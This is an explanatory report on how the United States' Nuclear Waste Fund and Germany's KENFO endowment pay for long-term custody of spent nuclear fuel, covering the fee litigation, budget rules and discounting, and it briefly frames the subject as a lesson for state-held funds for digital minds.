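# Funds for long-term custody of spent nuclear fuel in the United States and Germany, and what they imply for state-held funds for digital minds

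## Spent fuel, custody and the two ways of setting money aside

Spent nuclear fuel is fuel that has been used in a reactor and removed. It stays hot and dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years, so someone has to look after it long after customers have used the electricity and paid for it. The United States and Germany both decided that the nuclear industry should pay for that care in advance, but they collected the money differently. Under a 1982 law, the United States charged its nuclear utilities a fee on every kilowatt-hour in return for a disposal service that the government has never provided. In 2017 Germany took one large payment from its reactor operators and assumed their duty to store and dispose of the waste.

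A state-held fund for digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware, though people dispute whether any present AI system is one) would face a similar problem. A company that may not last would have to provide the money, which would have to cover hardware, energy and staff for a period nobody can predict. The American fund is more than four decades old and the German one nine years old, which is long enough to see what happens to such money once a state takes charge of it.

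### From the reactor to the cask

A utility removes a fuel assembly, a bundle of rods filled with uranium, when keeping it in the reactor costs more than loading a fresh one. The spent assembly looks unchanged and still contains about 95% of its original uranium, along with about 1% plutonium, according to Brett Rampal of the National Center for Energy Analytics (Rampal 2026, *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy*). Most of the trouble comes from the small remainder, which consists of fragments of split atoms and other elements heavier than uranium.

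Heat is the most pressing part of it. An assembly removed from a reactor spends at least five years in a deep pool of water next to it, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). It can then move to a dry cask, a sealed steel container filled with inert gas and wrapped in more steel or concrete, which sheds the remaining heat without fans or pumps. Utilities improvised this solution because they had built their pools for a short stay before disposal, and by the 1970s and 1980s the pools had limited room left and disposal was plainly decades away. The US nuclear regulator licensed the country's first dry storage site in 1986, at the Surry plant in Virginia. About 55% of American spent fuel is now in dry storage, according to Rampal.

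Pools and casks are both interim storage that keeps the fuel at the surface until someone can dispose of it. Rampal finds no harm to workers, the public or the environment from decades of storing spent fuel in the United States. That safety depends on people continuing to inspect the casks, guard the sites, hold the licence and pay the staff. This work is custody, which means keeping something safe over time whether or not a final solution exists. BGZ, the state-owned company that runs Germany's interim stores for waste from its power reactors, plans to spend about €2.5 billion between 2026 and 2030. Operating costs average €312.5 million a year, and about €530 million more will go on making the stores at reactor sites self-sufficient. These figures come from the German environment ministry's cost report (Bundesumweltministerium, *Bericht über Kosten und Finanzierung der Entsorgung bestrahlter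 Brennelemente und radioaktiver Abfälle*, 2025).

A repository is a deep underground facility for permanent disposal. The rock protects people from the waste without the guards and inspectors needed at the surface, whom no one can promise for as long as the waste stays dangerous. German planners are looking for a site that will be safe for a million years, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Endlagersuche* (2026) reports, and American regulators applied the same span to the one repository they have reviewed.

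Reprocessing chemically separates usable uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. Rampal, who favours it, argues that it could cut the period of isolation from hundreds of millennia to centuries. He concedes that some highly radioactive material would remain and need disposal, and that the plants are expensive. Japan has been building one since 1993, and its construction cost has reached $25 billion. Reprocessing therefore changes how much a country must bury and for how long, but the country still needs a repository, and custody until one opens.

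### How much there is, and where disposal stands

American power reactors have produced about 97,000 metric tons of spent fuel, measured by the heavy metal in the fuel when it was new, and may add 83,000 more by 2070. These figures come from the Department of Energy's budget request to Congress, *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Other counts range from 95,000 to more than 99,000 tons. The higher figure comes from a memo for a September 2026 congressional hearing, reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). Reactors discharge about 2,000 tons a year, so the counts differ by roughly two years of operation, and the difference doesn't affect the argument. The fuel is stored at some 75 sites in 33 states.

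Germany has much less, and the total has nearly stopped growing since its last reactors closed in 2023. The federal repository company, BGE, expects to dispose of about 10,100 tonnes of heavy metal in fuel assemblies, plus the waste from reprocessing, in about 1,750 casks (Dehmer (2026), in *Wo steht die Endlagersuche?*). Press reports give a slightly higher figure, about 1,900 containers. Part of the reprocessing waste had to come back from abroad, which took a good thirty years and ended in 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Ende einer Ära*, 2026). This high-level waste makes up 5% of Germany's nuclear waste but contains 99% of the radioactivity.

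Neither country has a repository for its spent fuel. In the United States, Congress settled on a single site in 1987, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, over the state's objections. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application two years later. A court made the regulator continue its review, and in 2015 the regulator found that the application met the safety requirements. The process then stopped again. About 300 formal objections remain open, and Congress has not provided the money to hear them. Even if Yucca Mountain opened, it would not be enough, because the law caps it at 70,000 tons and the country passed that amount long ago. The department has since turned to willing hosts. By September 2026 six states had signed memoranda about "Innovation Campuses", sites that would combine fuel production, reprocessing and waste disposal, but the memoranda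 express only an intention to keep exploring the idea.

Germany also abandoned a site, the salt dome at Gorleben. Engineers explored it from the 1970s, BGE ruled it out in 2020 on geological grounds, and workers are now filling in the mine. By 2024 the project had cost €2.0 billion, according to the Bundesumweltministerium. The new search began with the whole country under consideration. BGE has narrowed the area under study to less than 5% of German territory and plans to propose five to ten regions for surface exploration by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany narrows search for radioactive waste repository location* (2026). Under the official schedule, Germany will choose a site in 2031 and open the repository in 2050.

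The 2031 date is hard to believe, because the 2027 proposal must be followed by surface exploration, underground exploration and three separate decisions by the federal legislature. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany narrows nuclear waste repository search to under 5% of its land* (2026) reports that a study for Germany's nuclear waste regulator concluded in 2024 that the search could run into the 2070s. A repository can be built, and Finland granted the world's first operating licence for one in October 2026. But anyone paying for custody in Germany or the United States has to plan for many more decades of it.

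### Who pays when the firm has gone

The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes waste should pay to deal with it. Germany's Atomic Energy Act applies it directly by making producers of radioactive waste responsible for its safe disposal and its full cost. The American version was based on the slightly different idea that people who benefit from nuclear electricity should pay for disposal, so utilities passed the fee on to their customers. Either way, the money has to be collected while the reactor runs.

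The polluter-pays principle is hard to apply here because a reactor earns money for a few decades and its largest bills come due after it has closed. Germany's last reactors stopped selling electricity in 2023, and its repository will open in 2050 at the earliest, which leaves at least 27 years of costs without sales. In the United States, a quarter of the storage sites no longer have a working reactor. By the time the bills come due, the owner may have gone bankrupt, or its parent group may have left the reactor in a subsidiary with no other business. Once the company has disappeared, taxpayers in practice cover its debt, even if the law makes the polluter liable.

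Governments and companies have tried to close this gap with balance-sheet provisions, fees and endowments.

A provision is a company's estimate of what it will owe, recorded as a liability in its own accounts without any money having to leave the firm. German operators still use provisions to cover dismantling their reactors and packaging the waste, which will take about 20 years. At the end of 2024 these provisions came to about €17.7 billion. Auditors check the estimate, and the company must increase it if it proves too low, so the firm bears any rise in costs. However, the obligation will be met only if the company can still pay. Germany tried to reduce that risk in 2017 with a law that makes parent groups liable for their reactor subsidiaries.

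A fee moves money out of the company while the reactor is earning. American utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a federal account called the Nuclear Waste Fund. If a utility later goes bankrupt, the money it has already paid is safe, but the utility has to trust the state to deliver the service. The fee also ends when the reactor closes, so if the cost estimate turns out too low after most reactors have closed, few payers remain to make up the difference.

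An endowment invests a single lump sum and pays the costs out of the returns and the capital. The German example is KENFO, a public-law foundation that received the nuclear plant operators' money in 2017. With an endowment, the cost estimate has to be right on the day of payment, because no later instalment can correct it. Germany therefore charged the operators a risk surcharge on top of a base amount, and in return they will owe KENFO nothing more, however much costs rise.

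Germany therefore uses both provisions and an endowment, split according to when the costs arise. The companies kept the work of the next two decades, and the state took over the costs that run to the end of the century, as nobody knows which of the companies will still exist by then.

### What a distant bill costs today

Setting money aside for a distant bill takes less than the bill itself, because the money earns a return while it waits. The amount needed now is the present value of the future cost. For a cost C that falls due in n years, with money earning a yearly return r,

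present value = C / (1 + r)^n

and r in this formula is the discount rate. Take a bill of €100 million due in 50 years. At 4% a year, one euro grows to about €7.11 over that time, so a fund needs €100 million divided by 7.11, or about €14 million, today. At 3% a euro grows only to €4.38, and the fund needs about €23 million. A single percentage point on the return has raised the price of the same promise by more than 60%.

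This is why the discount rate is so contested. A company that has to pay now benefits from a high rate, while whoever inherits the bill would prefer a low one. Costs also rise while the money grows. The calculation for Germany's 2017 payment assumed a return of 4.58% a year, general inflation of 1.6% and a nuclear cost increase of 1.97%. Using these rates, the Bundesumweltministerium projects that all disposal costs, including those that stay with the companies, will total about €170 billion by 2099. The German state expects to cover this with the 2017 payment of about €24.1 billion, the companies' provisions and the returns on the money.

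The American fund shows how much interest can add. By Rampal's figures, utilities paid in about $22 billion, the government spent about $11.5 billion, and some $51 billion remains. Interest must therefore account for roughly $40 billion, nearly twice what the utilities paid in.

Even the right discount rate would not correct a bad estimate of C, and for a repository C is close to guesswork. When German lawmakers wrote the site-search act, they estimated that the search alone, before any construction, would cost about €2 billion. The ministry now concedes that this figure came from the text of the bill and not from a project plan, and that no reliable estimate is possible yet.

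### The two funds side by side

| | United States: Nuclear Waste Fund | Germany: KENFO |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Law of 1982; fee suspended in 2014 | Law and payment in 2017 |
| Who paid | Nuclear utilities, through their customers' bills | The power companies that operated reactors |
| How much | About $22 billion in fees; balance of $51 billion in September 2025 | About €24.1 billion: a base amount of €17.9 billion and a risk surcharge of €6.2 billion |
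| Who holds it | The federal government, in an account that the Department of Energy manages | A public-law foundation, separate from the federal budget |
| What the state promised | To start collecting spent fuel for disposal by 31 January 1998 | To store and dispose of the waste, with no further calls on the companies |
| What it has delivered | No disposal; $12.2 billion in damages to utilities, at taxpayers' expense | Interim storage in state hands since 2019–20; no repository site yet |
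| Sources | Hill Heat, Rampal, Department of Energy | Bundesumweltministerium, World Nuclear News |

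## The American fee: a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour in return for disposal

Congress set the terms of the American fee in section 302 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which is in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. Utilities paid the fee for 31 years. In 2014 the government had to stop charging it because the Department of Energy could not tell a court whether it was too high or too low.

### The terms

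Section 302 authorised the Secretary of Energy to sign contracts with anyone who produced or owned spent fuel. The owner would pay fees, and the department would take title to the fuel, transport it and dispose of it. In 1983 the department published the Standard Contract, a single text for everyone. Utilities had little choice about signing, because Congress barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, from issuing or renewing a licence for an operator who had neither signed nor begun negotiating in good faith.

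Utilities paid one mil, or a tenth of a cent, per kilowatt-hour on electricity sold from 7 April 1983 onwards. They also owed a one-time fee per kilogram for fuel burned before that date. The department had to set this fee at the equivalent of one mil for each kilowatt-hour the fuel had produced. Once a utility had paid the one-time fee, it had no further financial obligation for that fuel, even if disposal turned out to cost far more. The ongoing fee had much the same effect, since the Secretary could change the rate only for electricity not yet sold. Any shortfall on fuel already used would therefore fall on later customers or on taxpayers.

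Several utilities still owe the one-time fee. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists balances totaling about $2.8 billion, including interest, across eight states, with 45% of that in Illinois. Under the Standard Contract, these utilities must pay before the department accepts their fuel. It has accepted none, so the payments have never come due.

In return for the fees, the department promised to begin disposal by 31 January 1998. Congress fixed that date before anyone had chosen a site or even a type of rock. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, criticizes this in *Nuclear Waste Fund* as a very poor way to share risk, because the government committed itself to a deadline for a project quite unlike normal engineering.

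### What one reactor owed

Take a reactor with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts that runs 90% of the year. It generates

1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours

and if the utility sells all of it, the fee at $0.001 each comes to about $7.9 million a year. The real bill was a little lower, because a plant uses some of its own power and the grid loses more on the way to the customer. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Fee Adequacy Assessment Report* (2013) put the share that reaches a paying customer at 95.5%, which brings the example down to about $7.5 million.

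Nationwide the fee raised about $750 million a year. Reactors discharge roughly 2,000 tons of fuel a year, so the government collected about $375,000 for each ton it had promised to take. In its middle estimate of 2013, the department expected to spend $89 billion on about 141,000 tons of fuel, or roughly $630,000 a ton. The fee covered about 60% of that and interest had to supply the rest, so whether the fee was high enough depended on decades of investment returns as well as on the cost of a repository.

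The fee was also fixed in dollars, so inflation steadily reduced its value. In 1986 the department considered linking the fee to inflation but decided not to. In 2013 it projected that a mil collected in 2045 would be worth a little more than half what it was worth in 2012.

### The yearly review

Congress knew that the price might be wrong, so it required the Secretary to review each year whether the fee would cover the programme's costs, from finding a site to monitoring the repository after closure, and to propose a change if it was bringing in too much or too little. The 1982 law let either house of Congress block a change within 90 days. The Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes of this kind in 1983, and a federal appeals court later ruled that a change takes effect after 90 days, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop it. The Secretary therefore had power over the price,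 but no Secretary had proposed a change before the courts intervened.

For the review, the department first estimated the total system life-cycle cost, meaning everything the programme would spend from the first survey to the last monitoring visit. It then projected the fund's balance year by year, adding fees and interest and subtracting spending, to see whether any money would be left at the end. It repeated the projection with different assumptions about costs, inflation, interest rates and future nuclear generation.

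Until 1987 the department planned for two repositories and didn't know whether they would be in salt, volcanic tuff, basalt or crystalline rock, so its early reviews priced a range of scenarios. In 1986, 55 of 64 scenarios ended with money left over, but in 1990, 20 of 32 ended in deficit. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1992) reported that the programme could cost as much as $34 billion with two repositories. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already criticised the department's methods for not allowing adequately for uncertainties such as inflation. By 2008 the department expected a programme with a single repository, at Yucca Mountain, to cost $97 billion and run until 2129.

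The department left the fee unchanged throughout. Its policy was to recommend a change only when there was a compelling case, and it held that a single year's analysis would probably not be enough. In January 2009 more than 90% of its scenarios ended in surplus, the largest of them $433 billion, but it proposed no reduction because the previous year's results had been much less favourable. This caution made some sense, since the Secretary could not go back and collect more for electricity already sold, but it also meant that hardly any result could have changed the fee.

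### How disposal failed to arrive

In 1995 the Department of Energy admitted that it would miss the 1998 deadline and gave 2010 as the earliest possible date. Congress approved Yucca Mountain, the only candidate site since 1987, as the repository in 2002. In early 2009 the department postponed the date to 2020. A few months later the new Obama administration announced that Yucca Mountain was not a workable option, and in March 2010 the department moved to withdraw its licence application.

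A licensing board at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to allow the withdrawal, and its decision stood because the commissioners split evenly on whether to overturn it. The commission then stopped work on the application anyway, citing its budget. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), the administration requested no money for the project from fiscal year 2011 onwards, and Congress provided none. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, blame Nevada's opposition for the lack of money to move the project forward since 2010.

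The law did not change, so Yucca Mountain was still the only site the department could consider, and utilities still had to pay the fee. They were paying $750 million a year towards a repository that the government had said it would not build, and the department had no other repository planned.

### The regulators and utilities go to court

The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents the state officials who oversee electricity rates, sued together with nuclear plant operators in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies. The regulators were in effect suing on behalf of customers, who paid the fee through their electricity bills.

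In the first suit, *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2010), the plaintiffs asked the D.C. Circuit to order a fee review, since the Secretary had not issued one after dropping Yucca Mountain, and to suspend the fee in the meantime. After they had filed their briefs, the Secretary issued a review. The court dismissed the case because the request for a review was now moot and the request to suspend the fee was premature, since the plaintiffs could challenge the new review instead.

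The Department of Energy's review of the fee was easy to attack. It consisted of a decision to leave the fee unchanged and a memorandum from the director of the office that manages the Standard Contract. The memorandum contained no calculation of future costs or expected revenue. The director wrote that the department knew of no evidence that the fee was too high or too low, and that Yucca Mountain could serve as a stand-in for whatever repository the country eventually built. The department had already found the fee adequate based on the most recent cost estimate for Yucca Mountain, $97 billion.

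The plaintiffs argued that the Secretary had not made the comparison of costs and revenue that Congress had ordered. They said he could not rely on the cost of Yucca Mountain after abandoning it. They also said that since no programme had replaced it, there were no costs to set against the revenue, so any proper review would have to find the fee excessive and reduce it to zero. In *NEI Welcomes Federal Court's Denial of DOE's Waste Fee Appeal* (2014), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, similarly argued that the department could not judge the fee because there was no programme to evaluate.

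The government replied that the Secretary only had to review the fee once a year, in whatever way he saw fit, and had no duty to propose a change if he lacked the information to call it too high or too low.

In June 2012, Judge Laurence Silberman, writing for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel in the same dispute, rejected both parts of the government's case. He wrote that the government's reading would let the Secretary behave like an ostrich and keep the fee for as long as he avoided learning anything about it. Congress had told the Secretary to evaluate the fee, which meant investigating it. The department had also used Yucca Mountain as a stand-in without explaining why it had rejected the site or what made it typical of others. Finally, it had ignored the effect of delay. The Yucca Mountain estimate assumed heavy spending from 2011, but the fund would earn much more interest if that spending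 came decades later.

Silberman also found that the $97 billion figure was wrong because it included money already spent and the cost of burying the military's waste, for which utilities were not responsible. Without these, the utilities' share was about $66 billion, so the department had overstated its costs by about $30 billion in a case about whether it had counted them. At its current rate of interest, the fund could reach $66 billion in less than 20 years without further fees. That comparison was too favorable to the plaintiffs, because the $66 billion was estimated in the prices of the day and the cost would rise with inflation while the fund grew.

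The judges still didn't suspend the fee. They sent the matter back to the Secretary and gave him six months to do a valid review.

### Forty-two scenarios

The department's new review came in January 2013 and was thorough. By then the administration planned to replace Yucca Mountain with a small pilot store for spent fuel in 2021, a large one in 2025 and a repository in 2048, each in a community that agreed to host it. The department estimated what this system would cost through 2157.

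To estimate the cost of a repository at an unspecified site, analysts started from the Yucca Mountain estimate and removed costs specific to that site, such as a rail line nearly 300 miles long and titanium shields to keep water off the waste. They allowed $3.3 billion to evaluate possible sites, $8.5 billion to study and license the chosen one, and $7.8 billion to engineer and build the repository up to full operation. Finding and licensing a site would therefore cost more than building the repository. Waste packages, tunnelling and emplacing the fuel added further costs for each ton.

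The department then allowed for not knowing what type of rock the repository would be built in. A study by national laboratories had found that some of these costs would rise by about 80% in crystalline rock, the most expensive type, and fall by about 50% in bedded salt, the cheapest. The department applied that range to the whole programme. It combined the three cost levels with two assumptions about how much the military would contribute and seven forecasts of inflation and interest rates to make 42 scenarios.

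| Cost level | Total programme cost | Lowest final balance | Highest final balance | Scenarios ending in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $148–171 billion | –$2,048 billion | –$136 billion | 0 of 14 |
| Middle | $82–89 billion | –$36 billion | $2,744 billion | 12 of 14 |
| Low | $38–41 billion | $42 billion | $4,946 billion | 14 of 14 |

*All sums in 2012 dollars. Source: Department of Energy.*

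The projected final balance ranges from a deficit of $2.0 trillion to a surplus of $4.9 trillion, for a programme that would cost at most $171 billion, because of compound interest. Both extremes come from the economic forecast with the highest interest rate, 3.73% a year above inflation. At that rate, a gap of $1 billion grows to about $195 billion over the 144 years of the programme, compared with about $2 billion at the lowest forecast rate, 0.51%. Discounted back to the start at 3.73%, the two extremes are a shortfall of about $10 billion and a surplus of about $25 billion.

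A government could plan around those sums, and the department would have done better to present them, but they still range from deficit to surplus. The cost level determined whether there was a surplus or a deficit, and the interest rate mostly determined its size. Every high-cost scenario ended in deficit, every low-cost scenario ended in surplus, and the middle case ended in deficit only at the very lowest interest rate. The cost level depended largely on the type of rock at the site, which was unknown because nobody had chosen a site. The department wrote that choosing a site by consent made it impossible to attach meaningful probabilities to the cost estimates.

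The department found no compelling evidence for changing the fee. The Secretary, Steven Chu, went further and signed a determination that the fee was bringing in neither too much nor too little. His department's analysis did not support that, because it showed that the fee might be far too high or far too low, with no way to tell which.

### Why the court stopped the fee

In November 2013, the same panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the government. The court had held in 2012 that the Secretary must decide each year whether the fee is adequate, and the new review did not do so. Silberman wrote that a range of nearly $7 trillion was "absolutely useless" for that purpose and reminded the judges of the lawyer's song about razzle dazzle in the musical *Chicago*. Many agencies have to act under uncertainty, and an agency required to reach a conclusion can't meet that duty by saying that none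 is possible.

He then turned to the plan behind the numbers, which conflicted with the law. The administration assumed that the repository would not be at Yucca Mountain, the only site the Act allowed. It planned to open a temporary store before the regulator had licensed a repository, which Congress had forbidden so that the department couldn't use temporary stores as an excuse for delay. It would wait for a host state's consent, although Congress had kept the power to override a state's refusal. And it expected the repository to open in 2048, half a century after the legal deadline. Earlier reviews had also assumed small changes in the law, but Silberman thought it unreasonable to assume that Congress would reverse the whole scheme.

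The government complained that the court had forbidden it in 2012 to use the cost of Yucca Mountain and now would not let it use the cost of anything else. Silberman answered that the government had caused the problem itself, since it could have used Yucca Mountain's costs if it had still been pursuing the site.

The judges had already sent the question back to the department once, and they found its new answer so disingenuous that they saw no point in doing so again. To them, it seemed unfair to make utilities pay for a hypothetical option, whose cost the utilities might already have covered, until the department had some idea of how it would dispose of the waste. The court ordered the Secretary to propose to Congress that the fee be zero until he complied with the Act as written or Congress enacted another plan.

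The fee went to zero because the government had failed to justify any figure. The court made no finding about the right price, and it did not adopt the plaintiffs' claim that a proper review would have to find the fee excessive.

### The case for continuing to collect

In the 2013 review, the department had given its reasons for keeping the fee, and some of them are better than the ruling suggests.

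The department's legal argument started from the contract, under which utilities pay and the government owes them disposal in return. Neither the Act nor the Standard Contract made that exchange depend on a particular site. Utilities had benefited from this in 1996, when the same appeals court held that the government's duty to dispose of the fuel depended only on payment, not on a repository opening. The department argued that if the duty survives without Yucca Mountain, the payment should too. It added that utilities were already receiving damages for the delay. Silberman replied that the damages compensated them for the government's failure to collect the fuel, which was a separate wrong from its failure to review the fee.

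The department also argued that Congress had set the fee at one mil and that this figure applied unless a Secretary found it wrong, so a Secretary who couldn't tell should leave it alone. The court answered that Congress had also ordered a yearly evaluation, which would be pointless if failing to reach an answer always had the same result as finding the fee correct.

The strongest argument against a zero fee is that a utility never pays for disposing of the fuel it uses while the fee is zero. If the fund falls short, the cost will fall on utilities still running reactors when the fee returns. The department expected the number of these utilities to decline from the 2030s on, so each would pay a larger share.

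Silberman accepted that the cost might shift but said that any change in the fee has this effect. He also wrote that utilities would still have to pay for their waste eventually, because payments would resume if a later review found that the fund needed them. But only reactors still running at that point would pay the fee. At $750 million a year, the fees that utilities have not paid since May 2014 now come to about $9.4 billion before interest. This does no harm if the fund already holds enough, but otherwise those utilities have kept money that the fund needed.

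### From one mil to zero

The Secretary complied on 3 January 2014 by proposing a fee of zero in letters to Congress, but noted that he had not made the determination the Act requires. The department also petitioned the court to rehear the case, and the court refused in March. The department stopped collecting the fee on 16 May 2014 (World Nuclear News, *Zero day for US nuclear waste fee*, 2014). Neither the department nor Congress has since met the court's conditions for restoring it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Yucca Mountain is still the only authorised candidate site and still has no funding.

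In the 1980s the Department of Energy could justify its fee before it had chosen a site, because it had a lawful disposal programme and could estimate the cost for a few types of rock. By 2013 the law did not allow its strategy. Setting a fee for a service requires an estimate of what the service will cost, and that estimate requires a plan for providing it.

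## Money credited to the Nuclear Waste Fund and money that can be spent

Utilities stopped paying the fee in 2014, but the Nuclear Waste Fund has kept growing and now holds more than $51 billion. The Department of Energy can spend about $12 million of it a year. The fund is held in Treasury securities, which are promises by one part of the government to pay another. The department can turn them into money only after Congress passes an appropriation, a law that allows an agency to spend.

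### What the fund is

Congress created the fund in 1982 as a separate account in the Treasury. Under the U.S. Code, it consists of the utilities' fees, anything Congress appropriates to it, and some money left over from earlier waste work. The Department of Energy may use it only for waste disposal, which includes building and running repositories and storage facilities, research, and transport. When the fund holds more than it currently needs, the Secretary of Energy may ask the Treasury to invest the excess, but the U.S. Code allows investment only in obligations of the United States. The fund therefore can't own shares, property or another country's bonds, whereas Germany's KENFO invests outside the government.

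Hezir (2011), in *Budget and Financial Management Improvements to the Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF)*, a background paper for a federal commission on nuclear waste, points out that the government both owns and manages the money in federal trust funds, and that Congress can change its purpose by passing another law. In a private trust, by contrast, a trustee looks after assets that belong to someone else. Lawmakers often called the Nuclear Waste Fund a trust fund in the debates of 1982 but left those words out of the Act, so the White House budget office classed it as a "special fund". That label later made it easier to account for the fund's income and its spending separately.

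### The path of a dollar

In 1990, utilities collected money for waste disposal from their customers and sent it in quarterly payments to the Department of Energy, which deposited it in the fund. The waste programme didn't need most of its income yet, so the Treasury gave the fund securities in exchange for the unspent money and added that money to the government's general cash. It then helped to pay for whatever Congress had funded that year, such as soldiers' wages.

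The Treasury pays interest on the security by crediting the fund with more money to hold in securities. No cash enters or leaves the government. In testimony to Congress in 2015, the Congressional Research Service described this interest as a transfer within the federal budget that does not add to total federal receipts.

Getting the dollar out again takes longer. The department has to request it in its yearly budget, the White House budget office has to approve the request, and Congress has to appropriate the money. The Treasury redeems a security only after that. It spent the original dollar decades ago, so it has to raise a new one through taxes or borrowing.

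Congress removed one smaller hurdle to spending from the waste fund in 1982. The White House budget office normally controls when agencies can use money Congress has appropriated, but it has no such control over appropriations from the fund, as a budget file in OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* confirms.

### What the accounts record

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* covers the programme from 1983 to 30 September 2025.

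| Millions of dollars | 1983 to September 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from commercial utilities | 21,790 | 8 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37,349 | 1,947 |
| Received from taxpayers for military waste | 3,768 | 0 |
| Other appropriations from general taxation | 36 | 8 |
| **Total income** | **62,942** | **1,963** |
| Spent on Yucca Mountain and other work on a first repository | 7,530 | 2 |
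| Spent on a second repository | 109 | 0 |
| Spent on other waste work | 3,874 | 20 |
| **Total spending** | **11,513** | **22** |
| **Balance, and its change over the year** | **51,435** | **+1,932** |

*Source: Department of Energy. Figures may not add up because of rounding.*

Interest and other gains come to $37.3 billion. Adding the spending to the balance and subtracting the utilities' fees gives about $41 billion, but that includes $3.8 billion that taxpayers put in for the military's waste. Excluding the taxpayers' money, the programme has spent about $7.7 billion of the utilities' fees and the interest on them, or about 35 cents for every dollar that utilities paid.

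In the year to September 2025 the fund earned about $1.95 billion and the programme spent about $22 million. General taxation covered $7.9 million of that spending, for interim storage. The fund supplied at most $14 million, which is less than three days of its earnings. Of this, $4.1 million paid for the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an outside body that advises the department. Congress has appropriated $12.04 million from the fund for each of the last two fiscal years. At that rate the present balance would last more than 4,000 years, even if it earned no more interest.

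Some published balances are higher. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* gave $52.2 billion for September 2024, while the department's own figures imply $49.5 billion. The $2.7 billion difference matches the fees that utilities still owed then, mainly the one-time fee. Including such unpaid fees, the balance in September 2025 was about $54.2 billion.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) reports that the accounting firm KPMG found the fund's statements fair in all material respects, though it criticised weak controls over who could log in to the fund's financial systems. An audit of this kind establishes that the Treasury owes the fund what the books record, but not when anyone will be able to spend the money.

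### How the budget rules separated income from spending

The lawmakers who wrote the 1982 Act wanted to spare the programme from yearly fights over money. James McClure, who managed the bill in the Senate, promised an assured source of funds, and Morris Udall, his counterpart in the House, said that repository costs would not burden the federal budget. The Act gave the programme less protection than these promises suggested. An earlier Senate bill would have let the department spend money on interim storage without appropriations and kept the fund for it outside the federal budget. The final Act required appropriations, though lawmakers tried to soften the requirement by having the department submit its budget every three years. The department instead asked for money annually, as it did for its other programmes.

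Thomas Cotton of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, told a House subcommittee in October 1981 that a predictable income would not make the programme predictable. He warned that Congress might put off the waste programme whenever the budget was tight if it kept control of each year's spending. Hezir, who quotes this testimony, writes that this is what happened.

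The mechanism came from a series of laws against budget deficits, which the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future (2012) described in its final report. The Obama administration set up the commission, which had asked for Hezir's paper, after abandoning Yucca Mountain. Federal budgeting distinguishes mandatory spending, which permanent laws control, from discretionary spending, which needs a new appropriation. After the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, the White House budget office classified the waste fund's income as mandatory, so that it counted like tax revenue, and its spending as discretionary. Amendments in 1987 put that spending under the same limit as all other domestic programmes. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 set new limits and required Congress to find savings for any law that raised mandatory spending or cut mandatory income. Congress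 extended these rules in 1997.

Suppose utilities pay in $750 million in a year and the department needs $500 million for a repository. The $750 million reduces the deficit whether or not the department builds anything. The $500 million counts against the limit on discretionary spending, so the subcommittee that drafts the bill has to cut $500 million from something else, perhaps laboratories or flood defences. Members who want to protect those programmes have a reason to underfund the repository, and the fee doesn't help them because it doesn't raise the spending limit.

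Budget officials treated the fee this way because Congress had written its rate of one mil per kilowatt-hour into law, and because the fee depended on the programme's lifetime cost rather than on each year's appropriation. They usually classed such fees as mandatory. The commission said it could not believe that anyone had intended the result.

Comparing spending on military waste helps test whether the rules mattered, because Congress paid for the military's share of the same repository from the defence budget. In 2007 the department put that share at 19.6% of the programme's total cost, but defence money made up more than 61% of the programme's appropriations in the ten years to 2010, and 35% from its start to 2010. Congress evidently found it easier to pay for a repository from general taxes than from the fund that electricity customers had paid into for that purpose. By 2010 customers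 had paid in just over $16 billion, and Congress had appropriated $6.8 billion from the fund.

Hezir attributed the failure largely, but not entirely, to the budget process. The limits from the 1990s expired in 2002, although each spending bill still has to fit within an overall allocation, and Congress has given Yucca Mountain nothing since 2010, more because of politics than budget limits. Annual appropriations also let opponents block the site without repealing the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, by leaving the money out of each year's spending bill. According to a 2005 comparison that the commission cites, the United States was the only one of 11 countries whose legislature directly controlled, year by year, the spending of money collected for nuclear waste.

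### Fiction or legal claim

The $51 billion can be read as an accounting fiction. The cash is gone, and the fund holds what the commission called IOUs. The Treasury owes this money to the fund, so the debt and the asset cancel out in the government's combined accounts. If Congress released the balance tomorrow, taxpayers or lenders would have to supply every dollar, as they would if the fund had never existed.

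This is right about where the money would come from, and right that the fund may not have made the country any better prepared. If the fee led the government to borrow less from the public, today's debt is smaller and the government can more easily borrow when a repository needs building. If Congress instead responded to the smaller deficit by spending more on other things, the country saved nothing, though the fund's accounts would look the same.

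But by the same reasoning, every Treasury bond would be a fiction, because the government repays all of them out of later taxes or borrowing. The important question is whether the government can refuse to repay, and the other reading holds that it can't. The Congressional Research Service described the balance as a liability of the Treasury and a financial commitment to provide the money for the purposes of the 1982 Act. The government's financial report for 2011 also listed it as a liability. In 2002 a federal appeals court stopped the government from using the fund to pay utilities' damages for late disposal, because the Act did not permit that use.

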